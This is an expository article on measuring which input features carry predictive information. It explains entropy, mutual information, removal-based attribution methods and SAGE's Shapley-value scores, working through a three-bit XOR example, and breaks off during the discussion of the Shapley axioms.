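# Measuring which input features carry predictive information: SAGE and information bottleneck attribution

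## What it means for a feature to carry predictive information

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining machine-learning models. A model here is a function, usually fitted to example data, that takes an input and predicts an unknown quantity, called the label, such as whether a patient has a disease or which object a photograph shows. The input consists of features, which are single variables such as a patient's age, a pixel or a word. An attribution is a set of scores for how much each feature contributed. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, distinguish local explanations of one prediction, such as a single patient's diagnosis, from global explanations of a model's behaviour across a whole dataset.

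*Null importance* (2026) lists five meanings of "contributed": a feature may have a statistical association with the outcome, add information beyond the other variables, improve predictions, change the function that a model has learned, or have a causal effect. SAGE and information bottleneck attribution (IBA) are two methods closely tied to prediction, and both use units from information theory. SAGE divides a model's predictive power among its features, while IBA adds noise inside a network and counts the bits that must still pass for the prediction to hold.

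### Entropy, mutual information and loss

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y)),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten about 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin none. Now suppose that a fair coin lands out of sight and that a witness, who is right nine times in ten, reports the result. Call the report X. The uncertainty that remains on average after the report, H(Y|X), is 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the size of the drop:

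I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information for the witness is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that it responds to any kind of dependence, whereas a correlation coefficient responds mainly to straight-line relationships.

Conditional mutual information is the same kind of drop, with a third variable Z already in hand at the start:

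I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z).

A second witness who only repeats what the first one said adds 0 bits, while one who watched the coin independently and is just as reliable adds about 0.21 bits. The independent report would provide 0.53 bits alone, but it adds much less after the first because the two witnesses mostly agree.

These definitions assume known probabilities, but in practice one has only data. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) gives the easy case of three classes and a feature that takes four values, where twelve frequency counts are enough to estimate the joint distribution. Ten such features together would need about three million counts, and continuous variables are harder still. A trained model can avoid the need to estimate the joint distribution directly, because its loss estimates the remaining uncertainty.

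The loss in question is cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability that a model gave to the correct label. Write f(y|x) for the model's probability and p(y|x) for the true one. At a fixed input x the expected loss is Σ p(y|x) log₂ (1/f(y|x)). Multiplying and dividing by p inside the logarithm splits this into Σ p log₂ (1/p), which is the entropy of the label at x, and Σ p log₂ (p/f), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is never negative and is zero only when they agree. Averaging over inputs gives

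expected loss = H(Y|X) + average divergence between p and f.

No model can get its expected loss below H(Y|X), and only a model with exactly the right probabilities reaches it. In the coin example, someone who puts 90% on whatever the witness reports has an expected loss of 0.47 bits. Someone who trusts the witness too much and puts 99% on the report has an expected loss of 0.68 bits, which is 0.21 bits higher.

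Predictive power can then mean how much a set of features lowers expected loss below that of a constant prediction. The best constant prediction is the overall frequency of each label, and its loss is H(Y). For a perfect model, the reduction is therefore H(Y) − H(Y|X), the mutual information. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) derives this result for any subset of the features. For an imperfect model, the reduction is smaller by the average divergence. The overconfident forecaster, for example, reduces the loss by only 0.32 bits, although the report carries 0.53 bits of information. (Most software uses natural logarithms and so gives losses in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.) These results apply to expected loss over the whole population. A model that has memorised its training labels can have a loss far below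 H(Y|X) on the training data.

### Redundancy and synergy

If a model had only one feature, we could score that feature by its predictive power. With two or more, features may carry overlapping information, which is called redundancy, or some information may exist only in their combination, which is called synergy. Liardi and colleagues illustrate both with letters. Two letters containing the same plain message are redundant. The letters are synergistic if one is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, because neither alone conveys anything about the message, but together they convey all of it.

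Correlation between two features is a poor guide to whether they are redundant or complementary. Guyon and Elisseeff give an example of two features that look redundant because they have the same relation to the label, yet using both improves class separation by a factor of √2 because averaging reduces noise. An independent second witness adds information in the same way. They also show that very highly correlated features can still complement each other. One feature makes the other superfluous only when the two are perfectly correlated.

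It would be convenient to measure the overlap and the synergy separately and then hand each out by some rule. Ordinary information theory doesn't allow this, for a reason that a count of equations makes plain. Suppose that the information two features hold about Y consists of a redundant part R, parts U1 and U2 that are unique to each feature, and a synergistic part S. Then

I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

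I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

The three quantities on the left can be computed from the probabilities, but the right side has four unknowns. Subtracting the information each feature carries alone from their joint information leaves S − R, so equal amounts of redundancy and synergy cancel. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, built an example with one bit of each, where the difference is zero.

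Closing the gap requires an additional definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. In 2010, Williams and Beer proposed the general scheme, partial information decomposition, along with a measure of redundancy. Other researchers soon criticized the measure because it finds a full bit of redundancy between two independent bits when the label is the pair of them. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since then, and some of the properties researchers want from such a measure contradict one another. The problem gets worse with more features. In *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu and Clark (2025) review a case with three sources in which the parts add up to more than the total, and prove that with more than three sources, no decomposition built on the usual scheme can be consistent for every subset.

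The underlying theory doesn't determine how to divide credit for information that features share, so an attribution method that returns one number per feature has to divide it by convention. If two features carry the same information, each could get full credit, half, or none, since the other would suffice. The right choice may depend on the user. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area largely overlap. Someone interested in what each contributes uniquely would want to discount both, while someone who only wants useful predictors would have no reason to.

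### An example with three bits

A small example has both effects at once. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1. Let X3 be a copy of X1. Let Y be X1 XOR X2, meaning that Y is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they match. Four cases can occur, all equally likely:

| X1 | X2 | X3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

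Y is 1 half the time, so it has one bit of uncertainty, which the three features together remove entirely. Griffith and Koch use the same construction to argue that copying a feature should not change the amount of synergy.

Perhaps the most natural score for a feature is its mutual information with the label. In the two rows where X1 is 0, Y is 0 in one and 1 in the other. The same is true of the rows where X1 is 1, and of the rows for either value of X2 or X3, so each feature alone has 0 bits of mutual information with Y.

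An alternative is to leave a feature out, retrain the model on the rest, and measure how much the loss rises. Without X1, the model can still compute Y from X2 and X3, so the loss does not rise. It does not rise without X3 either, because the model can use X1 and X2. Without X2, the model has only X1 and its copy X3, which together give no information about Y, so the loss rises by the full bit.

| Feature | Information alone | Cost of leaving it out |
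|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| X2 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| X3 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Selecting features by the middle column would discard three features that together determine the label completely. Selecting by the right-hand column would keep only X2, which predicts the label no better than chance on its own. The leave-one-out scores happen to add up to one bit, the correct total, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem. Deleting the copy first does not help much. With only X1 and X2 present, leaving out either one loses one bit, so the scores add up to two bits for a label that contains only one. X1's score also rises from 0 to 1, although its relation to Y has not changed.

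Researchers have long known about this difficulty. In *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) tried four definitions of relevance on a nearly identical problem, with a negated copy and two extra features unrelated to the label. Under two of the definitions, only the feature corresponding to X2 was relevant. Under another, no feature was, and under the remaining one, every feature was, including the two unrelated ones. They therefore proposed two grades of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if dropping it from the full set loses information about the label, and weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information to at least one smaller set. In our example, X2 is strongly relevant, and X1 and X3 are weakly relevant. This seems to be the right description, though it doesn't give the amount of information each feature carries.

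Real data rarely contains exact copies of a feature, but near equivalents are common. John and colleagues note that when a programmer encodes a four-valued attribute such as colour as four yes-or-no inputs, any one of the four follows from the other three, so most definitions of relevance count them all as irrelevant. In images, neighbouring pixels share so much information that Covert and colleagues got meaningless scores when they left out one pixel at a time and retrained a classifier of handwritten digits.

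One response is that the two columns measure different things, and each is suitable for its own purpose. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, imagine a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know which of them are associated with the disease, or whether a particular test is necessary given all the others, and no single score gives insight into more than one such type of association. Reyero Lobo and colleagues go further and turn the second question into a minimum requirement: a feature should score zero if and only if it adds nothing once all the others are available. However, they assume that no feature is an exact function of the rest, which rules out the three-bit example, and they suggest filtering out repeated features beforehand. This is reasonable for selecting variables, but when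 the goal is to divide credit, whoever does the filtering still has to decide how to treat features that are determined by the others.

### What the data hold and what a model uses

Both columns describe the data, so they would be the same whatever model someone had already trained, as long as the retrained models were good enough to find the predictive information in the data. Covert and colleagues therefore distinguish universal predictive power, the reduction in loss that the best possible model could get from a set of features, from model-based predictive power, the reduction that a particular model gets.

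The information that data hold about Y can differ completely from the information a model uses. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and cannot represent XOR, does no better on the three-bit problem than answering "50%" every time, so it uses none of the one bit that the data hold about Y. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a general measure that counts only the information a restricted class of models can extract, and that equals mutual information when there is no restriction. Its example is an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is of no use to anyone who can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information under this measure, whereas processing a message can never increase its mutual information with anything.

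Two models can predict perfectly and still use different features. Suppose X1 and X3 are equal in every case that can occur, and the correct answer is X1 XOR X2. One model might compute X1 XOR X2 and ignore X3, while another computes X3 XOR X2 and ignores X1. Both always give the correct answer, so no amount of ordinary test data will distinguish them. Only an input where X1 and X3 differ would do so.

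Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same split on real records. They used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and withheld body mass index. A scoring rule that breaks the links between features gave body mass index no credit, which correctly describes the model. A rule that preserves those links gave it some credit, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

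They argue that the better answer depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know how the bank's actual model behaves. In their simulation, changing the features that the link-breaking rule ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by the rule that respects correlations. A biologist uses a model to learn which genes affect the response. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the rule that respects correlations recovered more of the 40 from a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Even the link-breaking rule spread credit more widely when the model was an elastic net, a linear model that shares its weights among correlated genes. Both tests used linear models, and the drug response was a plain sum of gene activities plus noise, so the results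 illustrate the distinction but are weaker evidence of its size elsewhere.

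## Removing features, and when removal measures information

Measuring the predictive power of some features requires a model's prediction from those features alone, which most trained models cannot provide. A classifier of 28-by-28-pixel images expects 784 numbers, so leaving one out means deciding what to put in its place. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues identify 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of features, and show that three choices define each method: how it removes features, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises the results. They trace the idea of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which identifies a cause by removing one circumstance and checking whether the outcome changes.

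The table includes eight of the methods. Occlusion covers part of an image and records how the prediction changes. A permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset, so each row gets another row's value. LIME fits a simple additive model to the original model's outputs on many altered copies of one input. SHAP and SAGE both use the Shapley value, a player's average contribution to a group's payoff over all orders in which the players could join. L2X and INVASE train a second network to select a few features for each input.

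| Method | How it removes features | What it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Removes one feature or patch at a time |
| Permutation test | Marginal sampling | Loss over the dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
| LIME (for images) | Default values, such as grey | One prediction | Fits an additive model |
| SHAP | Conditional or marginal sampling | One prediction | Shapley value |
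| SAGE | Conditional sampling (marginal in practice) | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |
| L2X | Surrogate model | Gap between partial and full output for one input | Picks a subset of fixed size |
| INVASE | Training with missing inputs | Expected loss for one input | Picks a subset, with a penalty on size |
| Retraining without a feature | Separate models | Loss over the dataset | Removes one feature at a time |

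Many of these methods differ in only one or two columns. For example, replacing the Shapley value in SAGE with the removal of a single feature gives a conditional version of the permutation test. The choices are also independent of one another. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), a shorter account of the framework, treats every unused combination as a viable new method.

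The last column mostly affects how a method treats redundancy and synergy. Here u(S) is the watched behaviour when the model has only the features in a set S, and D is the full set. Removing feature i from the full set gives the score u(D) − u(D without i). Adding it to the empty set gives u(i alone) − u(nothing). Each of these scores uses a single comparison, whereas the Shapley value averages over the exponentially many sets that the feature could join. LIME's additive model can reproduce all three, depending on how the fit weights each subset.

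### The removal rules

A removal rule has to turn a model of all the features into a function of any subset of them. Covert and colleagues require that this function match the original model when every feature is present, and that it give the same output for any two inputs that agree on the features kept. Some popular rules break the second condition. For tabular data, LIME replaces a removed category with one drawn from the other categories. A yes-or-no feature therefore always flips when LIME "removes" it, so the output still depends on its original value.

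The three-bit example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the model computes X1 XOR X2, and we remove X1 from the input X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 1, for which the correct answer is 1.

The simplest rule replaces the missing feature with a fixed **default value**, such as zero, grey or the column's average. With X1 set to 0, the model computes 0 XOR 0 and outputs 0, which is wrong because the rule gave X1 a false value. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) still uses this rule because it is simple and suits many other attribution methods.

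**Blurring.** Some image methods blur a region to remove it. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves large smooth objects, such as mountains, visible. The blurred pixels are still a function of the original ones, so blurring also breaks the second condition.

**Marginal sampling.** This rule fills in the missing features from randomly chosen rows of the data and averages the predictions. In the example, the drawn X1 is equally often 0 and 1, so the average prediction is 50%. Some draws pair X1 = 0 with X3 = 1, a combination that never occurs. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) notes that such combinations force a model to extrapolate, though it still uses marginal sampling by default.

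**Conditional sampling.** Here the filled-in values must be plausible given the features that remain. The restricted model is

f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S],

the average prediction over all inputs that share the known values x_S. Since X3 = 1 implies X1 = 1, the prediction is 1, which is correct. The difficulty is that nobody has the conditional distributions, and there is a different one for every subset and every set of known values. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) explains that the standard implementation of SAGE falls back on marginal sampling for this reason.

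**A surrogate model.** Instead of sampling, one can train a second model to imitate the first while random subsets of its inputs are missing. It approaches the conditional average because, for any function g of the known features,

E[(f(X) − g(X_S))²] = E[(f(X) − f_S(X_S))²] + E[(f_S(X_S) − g(X_S))²].

The first term on the right does not depend on g, so the best imitation is g = f_S. An analogous result holds for cross-entropy. In their SAGE paper, Covert and colleagues use this fact to argue for conditional averaging, because it stays as close as possible to the full model. A rule that strays further may exaggerate how much removing a feature hurts performance.

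**Training with missing inputs.** One can also train the original model on incomplete inputs. Zeros may again fill the gaps, but the model learns that they mean "missing". An extra input listing which features are present helps the model distinguish these zeros from real ones. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions approach the correct probabilities given the known features, as long as the hidden features are chosen at random. This requirement applies to surrogates too. L2X and INVASE train their selectors and predictors jointly, so the choice of features can itself carry information about the hidden ones, and the predictions may no longer match conditional averages.

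The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each subset of features. In the example, a model given only X2 and X3 would learn X3 XOR X2 and predict correctly. If every model is optimal, the predictions again match those from conditional averaging. However, this approach requires 2^d models for d features, and the smaller models don't use the one under study.

Covert and colleagues used a census dataset with 12 features, few enough to train separate models, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They compared the explanations from other removal rules with those from the separate models for 256 people. Surrogates came closest on average but occasionally made large errors. Default values and uniform random values tended to give explanations very different from the reference. Marginal sampling was sometimes competitive with the surrogate. It also gave almost the same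 results as drawing each missing feature independently, which suggests that the dependencies in this dataset were weak or that the model did not capture them. Marginal sampling may therefore do worse on strongly related features than this comparison suggests.

### Why conditional averaging is the only consistent rule

A prediction from partial inputs estimates the label's probability given the known features. The estimates for different subsets of features must therefore be consistent with one another under the rules of probability, but marginal sampling can produce estimates that are not.

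Suppose a model gives an event probability 1 when X1 and X3 differ and 0 when they are equal, and X3 is always a copy of X1 in the data. With no features known, marginal sampling draws X1 and X3 from the same row, so they match and the prediction is 0. With X3 known, it draws X1 from any row, regardless of its X3 value, and the prediction is 0.5 whether X3 is 0 or 1. Someone using these predictions would believe the event was impossible while knowing that seeing X3 would change their estimate to 0.5 whatever its value. Probability theory rules this out, because the estimate before seeing X3 must be the average of the possible estimates after seeing it.

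Covert and colleagues call a rule consistent with a distribution q over inputs if its predictions for all subsets obey the laws of probability together with q. They prove that, for a given model and a given q, only one such rule exists. Write R for the removed features, and read f(y|x) as the probability q(y|x) of label y given the full input. The proof is short:

q(y|x_S) = Σ q(y, x_R | x_S)

= Σ q(y | x_S, x_R) q(x_R | x_S)

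= Σ f(y | x_S, x_R) q(x_R | x_S),

where each sum runs over the possible values of the removed features. The first line adds up the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases. The second applies the definition of conditional probability, and the third puts in the model. The last line is the model's output averaged over the conditional distribution of what is missing. Nothing in the steps leaves room for a choice, so any rule that gives a different answer violates one of the two laws. It remains to check that removing features in two stages gives the same answer as removing them all at once, and it does. A parallel proof covers models that predict a number.

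If q is the true distribution of the data, the result is conditional sampling. Drawing every missing feature independently is instead consistent with a distribution in which features have the same individual frequencies but are independent of one another. Setting features to zero is consistent with a distribution in which they are always zero. Marginal sampling is consistent with the true distribution when the features are independent.

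A consistent prediction can still be wrong, because averaging a bad model over the right distribution does not correct the model. The theorem also assumes that the output for a partial input should be a belief about the label. This assumption is right for measuring information, but not necessarily for studying how the model's calculation responds when one of its inputs changes. That is a question about an intervention, and there is no particular reason to require those responses to obey Bayes' rule.

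### How a drop in loss becomes mutual information

The model behaviours that a method measures when it removes features have an exact meaning in information theory if the method removes features by conditional sampling and the model is optimal, so that f(y|x) = p(y|x). The most important of these behaviours for SAGE is the loss over the whole dataset.

Start with the restricted model. Averaging the correct probabilities over the missing features gives the correct probabilities for the features that remain:

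f_S(y|x_S) = E[p(y|X) | X_S = x_S] = p(y|x_S).

An optimal model therefore stays optimal when features are removed. Its expected cross-entropy loss is

E[log₂ (1/p(Y|X_S))] = H(Y|X_S).

With no features at all, the same averaging leaves the overall frequency of each label, the best constant prediction, whose loss is H(Y). Predictive power is the difference between the two losses:

predictive power of S = H(Y) − H(Y|X_S) = I(Y;X_S).

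The gain from adding a feature i to a set S follows by subtraction:

I(Y;X_S,X_i) − I(Y;X_S) = H(Y|X_S) − H(Y|X_S,X_i) = I(Y;X_i|X_S).

This explains the two columns of scores in the three-bit example. Adding a feature to the empty set measures I(Y;X_i), and removing it from the full set measures its conditional mutual information with Y given all the other features. *Null importance* defines two kinds of statistically irrelevant feature, those for which the first quantity is zero and those for which the second is zero.

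Covert and colleagues derive similar interpretations for each of the other behaviours. The table omits constants that do not depend on S, since they cancel in comparisons between subsets.

| Watched behaviour | What it equals | Needs an optimal model? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of label y for one input | The conditional probability p(y given x_S) | Yes |
| Minus the loss on one labelled input | Pointwise mutual information between y and x_S | Yes |
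| Minus the expected loss for one input, over its possible labels | Minus the KL divergence between the label's distribution given x and given x_S | Yes |
| Minus the loss over the dataset | Mutual information between the label and X_S | Yes |
| Minus the loss for one input, measured against the model's full output | Minus the KL divergence between the full and partial outputs | No |
| Minus the loss over the dataset, measured against the model's full output | Mutual information between the model's output and X_S | No |

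Pointwise mutual information is log₂ (p(y|x_S)/p(y)), the amount by which the known features make the actual label less surprising. Unlike mutual information, it can be negative. For the witness who reports the coin correctly 90% of the time, it is log₂ (0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, when the report is right and log₂ (0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits, when the report is wrong. The average over many tosses is the mutual information, 0.53 bits. A feature that is informative across a dataset can likewise be misleading for a particular patient.

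The KL divergence in the third row measures how far the label's probabilities given only the chosen features are from its probabilities given all the features. INVASE searches for a small set of features that keeps this divergence small. Because the divergence averages over the labels that could have occurred, a single unlikely observed label does not count against a feature.

For a numerical label and squared error, the same derivation gives explained variance, Var(Y) − E[Var(Y|X_S)], instead of bits. Converting this to mutual information requires further assumptions, such as that labels are normally distributed around their predicted values. Otherwise, Covert and colleagues recommend reading the results as variances.

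### When the model is not optimal

Real models are not optimal, and Covert and colleagues call the assumption of optimality "optimistic". They argue that training pushes a model towards the optimum, so the scores approximate the quantities in the table. The quality of the approximation depends on the model, and for the dataset loss we can say what goes wrong.

The earlier split of loss into entropy and divergence applies to restricted models as well. Let G_S be the average divergence between the true probabilities p(y|x_S) and the restricted model's probabilities f_S(y|x_S). Then

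predictive power of S = I(Y;X_S) − (G_S − G_∅),

where G_∅ is the divergence when no features are known. Averaging over missing features can bring the true and predicted probabilities closer together, but it cannot push them further apart on average. G_S is therefore never smaller than G_∅. It follows that with exact conditional sampling, a model's predictive power is at most the mutual information, and a low score does not show that a feature carries little information. It may only mean that the model failed to use it.

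The size of the error also depends on how importance is summarized. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* proves that the error in a SAGE value depends on the excess loss of the restricted models, summed over all feature subsets, whereas leaving out one feature and retraining involves only two models. For squared error, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) shows that conditional SAGE converges to its population value if the fitted model converges to the optimum.

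The last two rows of the table need no optimal model because they concern the model's output, not the real label. If a label Z is drawn at random from the model's predicted probabilities, the restricted model gives the exact distribution of Z given the known features, by the same averaging as before. This holds even if Z does not resemble Y. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses a squared-error version of this idea. Its measure is minus the variance of the model's output when no features are known, and rises to zero when all of them are.

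However, the score no longer reflects whether the model is right. Suppose a model of the three-bit problem always puts 99% on the wrong answer. The features carry 0.92 bits about the model's output, nearly the maximum, but the model's predictive power is −5.64 bits, because its predictions are much worse than answering "50%" every time. A developer could use the first number to learn what drives the model's output, but needs the second to learn which features help it predict.

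### What other removal rules measure

With any removal rule other than conditional sampling, even an optimal model can give scores that have little to do with information. In the three-bit problem, a nearly optimal model puts 99% on X1 XOR X2. When X1 is removed, X2 and X3 still determine the label, so they carry one bit. Conditional sampling gives them a predictive power of 0.99 bits. Marginal sampling gives 0 bits, because every prediction becomes 50%. Setting X1 to zero gives −2.33 bits, because the model then puts 99% on the wrong label half the time.

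Replacing features with zeros measures how the output differs between the real input and one altered input. This is a legitimate test of sensitivity to that change, but the result depends on the replacement value. When Covert and colleagues used zeros to explain a classifier of handwritten digits, pixels that were already zero always received a score of zero, because removing them changed nothing. Yet blank pixels can be highly informative. For example, the empty space at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. Replacing features with their averages has a somewhat better justification, since it matches conditional sampling if the features are independent and the model is linear, but few of the models that people want explained are linear.

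Blurring a region tests how sensitive the prediction is to losing fine detail. If the prediction changes little, the region could be unimportant, or its broad shapes and colours could be enough for the model to recognise it.

Marginal sampling is common, but it can give a feature a negative score only because it breaks the links between features. Ewald and colleagues found this in a simulated example with two dependent features. When neither feature was known, the sampled values kept their natural relationship. Making one of them known broke the relationship, and the predictions got worse. Permutation tests have a related problem. They can give a high score to a feature that is not associated with the label but is associated with features that are. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) describes a decomposition of the permutation score into three components. Only one is wanted,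 and it is the quantity estimated by retraining the model without the feature.

The main argument for marginal sampling is that a feature the model does not use gets no credit, as body mass index illustrated in the health survey. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also find that the marginal version of SAGE meets their minimum requirement for features that add nothing beyond the other features, while the conditional version fails it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) state in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that marginal and conditional sampling agree only when features are independent, and that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

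Marginal sampling is attractive because it gives no credit to features a model does not use, but in an audit for discrimination this can hide what the auditor is looking for. Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that does not use race but does use postal codes, which are correlated with it. Marginal sampling gives race a score of zero, which accurately describes the model's inputs. Conditional sampling can give race a positive score, because knowing a person's race helps predict the model's output.

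## SAGE: dividing a model's predictive power among its features

A removal rule and a loss together define the predictive power of every subset of features. Twelve features have 4,096 subsets and thirty have more than a billion, which is too many values to read one by one. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) reduces these values to one score per feature.

### The definition

The method starts from the restricted model f_S of the last section, the model's average prediction over all inputs that share the known values. In *Supplementary Materials for Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), the predictive power of a set S is

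v_f(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)],

where ℓ is the loss and f_∅ is the prediction with no features known. The empty set therefore has a predictive power of zero, and the full set D has the total amount by which the model beats its own average prediction.

Now put the features in some order and reveal them to the model one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the drop in loss at the moment it arrives. This credit depends on the order, just as a second witness to a coin toss is worth less than the first, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. The average is the SAGE value of feature i:

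φ_i = (1/d) Σ [v_f(S ∪ {i}) − v_f(S)] / C(d−1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and C(d−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. The formula uses sets rather than orders because the arrangement of the features before i doesn't matter. Each set's weight is the probability that exactly those features come before i in a random order. The number of features before i is equally likely to be anything from 0 to d−1, which gives the factor 1/d, and all sets of a given size are equally likely, which gives the factor 1/C(d−1, |S|).

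The two simplest scores therefore keep a fair amount of influence. With 12 features, the gain from adding a feature to the empty set and the loss from removing it from the full set each have a weight of 1/12. The gain from adding it to any one of the 462 possible sets of five other features has a weight of only 1/5,544.

### The six orders of the three-bit example

In the three-bit example, Y is X1 XOR X2 and X3 is a copy of X1. Suppose the model always predicts Y correctly. With conditional sampling, a set of features has a predictive power of one bit if it contains X2 and at least one of X1 and X3, and zero otherwise. In each of the six orders in which the features can be added, a single feature completes the first such set and gets the whole bit.

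| Order | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 | Credit to X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

These scores show that all three features are useful, which measuring the information in each feature alone does not. X1 and X3 get some credit even though either can replace the other, whereas leave-one-out scores give them none. X2 scores highest because no other feature can replace it.

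Conditional SAGE gives these scores whichever of the two copies the model uses, because the restricted models are the same either way. X3 therefore gets a sixth of a bit even if the model doesn't use it.

The copy also changes the score of X2, even though X2 and the label stay the same. Without X3, X1 and X2 get half a bit each. Adding X3 raises X2 to 2/3 of a bit and leaves 1/3 for X1 and X3 together. In general, if X1 appears k times in the data, X2 gets one bit unless it comes first, which happens in a fraction 1/(k+1) of the orders. Its score is therefore k/(k+1), and the copies of X1 split the remaining 1/(k+1) equally. When X1 appears nine times, X2 gets 0.9 bits.

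One remedy is to treat related features as a single player. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) suggests this for cases such as several measurements from the same medical device. If X1 and X3 form one group, the group and X2 each get half a bit again. But someone has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the scores.

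### What the score equals for an optimal model

For a classifier that gives the correct probabilities, the drop in cross-entropy from adding X_i to a set S is the conditional mutual information I(Y;X_i|X_S), as the last section showed. Substituting this into the Shapley formula gives

φ_i = (1/d) Σ I(Y;X_i|X_S) / C(d−1, |S|).

A SAGE value is then a weighted average of the information a feature adds about the label, taken over every set of other features we might already know. For X1 in the example, the known features could be none, X2, X3 or both, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. X1 adds information only when X2 alone is known, and it then adds one bit, so its SAGE value is 1/6 bit.

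Conditional mutual information is never negative, so neither are the SAGE values of an optimal classifier. A value of zero means that the feature adds nothing to any set of the other features, which makes it neither strongly nor weakly relevant in the sense of John and colleagues. A positive value doesn't imply that the feature depends on the label when taken alone, or that it adds anything once all the others are available, as Interpretable Machine Learning's course slides *Shapley Additive Global Importance (SAGE)* point out. X1 and X2 both have positive values although neither depends on the label when taken alone, and X1 also adds nothing once all the others are available.

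For a numerical label and squared error, the optimal model predicts the mean of Y given the features, and the formula becomes

φ_i = (1/d) Σ E[Var(E[Y|X_S, X_i] | X_S)] / C(d−1, |S|).

Each term measures how much the best prediction still varies with X_i when X_S is fixed. If learning X_i would change the prediction a lot, the feature adds a lot of predictive power to S.

An example in the slides shows how SAGE handles an interaction. Let x1 to x4 be independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1, and let y = x1x2 + x3 plus noise. The product x1x2 and x3 each account for one unit of variance. Removing any one of x1, x2 and x3 leaves one more unit unexplained, so a method that removes features one at a time scores all three equally. The SAGE values are 1/2 for x1, 1/2 for x2, 1 for x3 and 0 for x4. They add up to the two units that the features explain, whereas the one-at-a-time scores add up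 to three.

These formulas divide universal predictive power, which the first section contrasted with the model-based kind. In symbols, it is

v(S) = min E[ℓ(ŷ, Y)] − min E[ℓ(g(X_S), Y)].

The first minimum is over all constant predictions ŷ, and the second is over all functions g of the known features. Model-based predictive power v_f equals v for every subset of features when the model is optimal and its predictions stay optimal after averaging over the missing features. This holds for cross-entropy when the model predicts the correct probabilities, and for squared error when it predicts the conditional mean. Covert and colleagues extend this result to all strictly proper scoring rules, which are losses that a forecaster can minimise only by reporting the true probabilities.

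It fails for absolute error. Suppose three equally common groups have labels 0, 0 and 9, and a model uses a feature identifying the group to predict every label exactly. With the feature removed, the prediction becomes the model's average, 3, which gives an average error of 4. The best constant prediction is the median, 0, which gives an average error of 3. So the feature's value is 4 under v_f and 3 under v, even though the full model is perfect.

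If the model is poor, its SAGE values can differ greatly from the Shapley values of v. For example, when a logistic regression predicts 50% for every three-bit input, all three features have a SAGE value of zero, while the Shapley values of v are still 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

### What the Shapley axioms mean for features

SAGE takes its rule for sharing credit from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies four conditions. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) lists them as efficiency, symmetry, dummy and additivity.

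**Efficiency** requires the scores to add up to the whole payoff, so SAGE values sum to v_f(D), the model's total predictive power. This total is negative for a model that does worse than its average prediction, such as the one in the last section that put 99% on the wrong answer, so its SAGE values can't all be positive.

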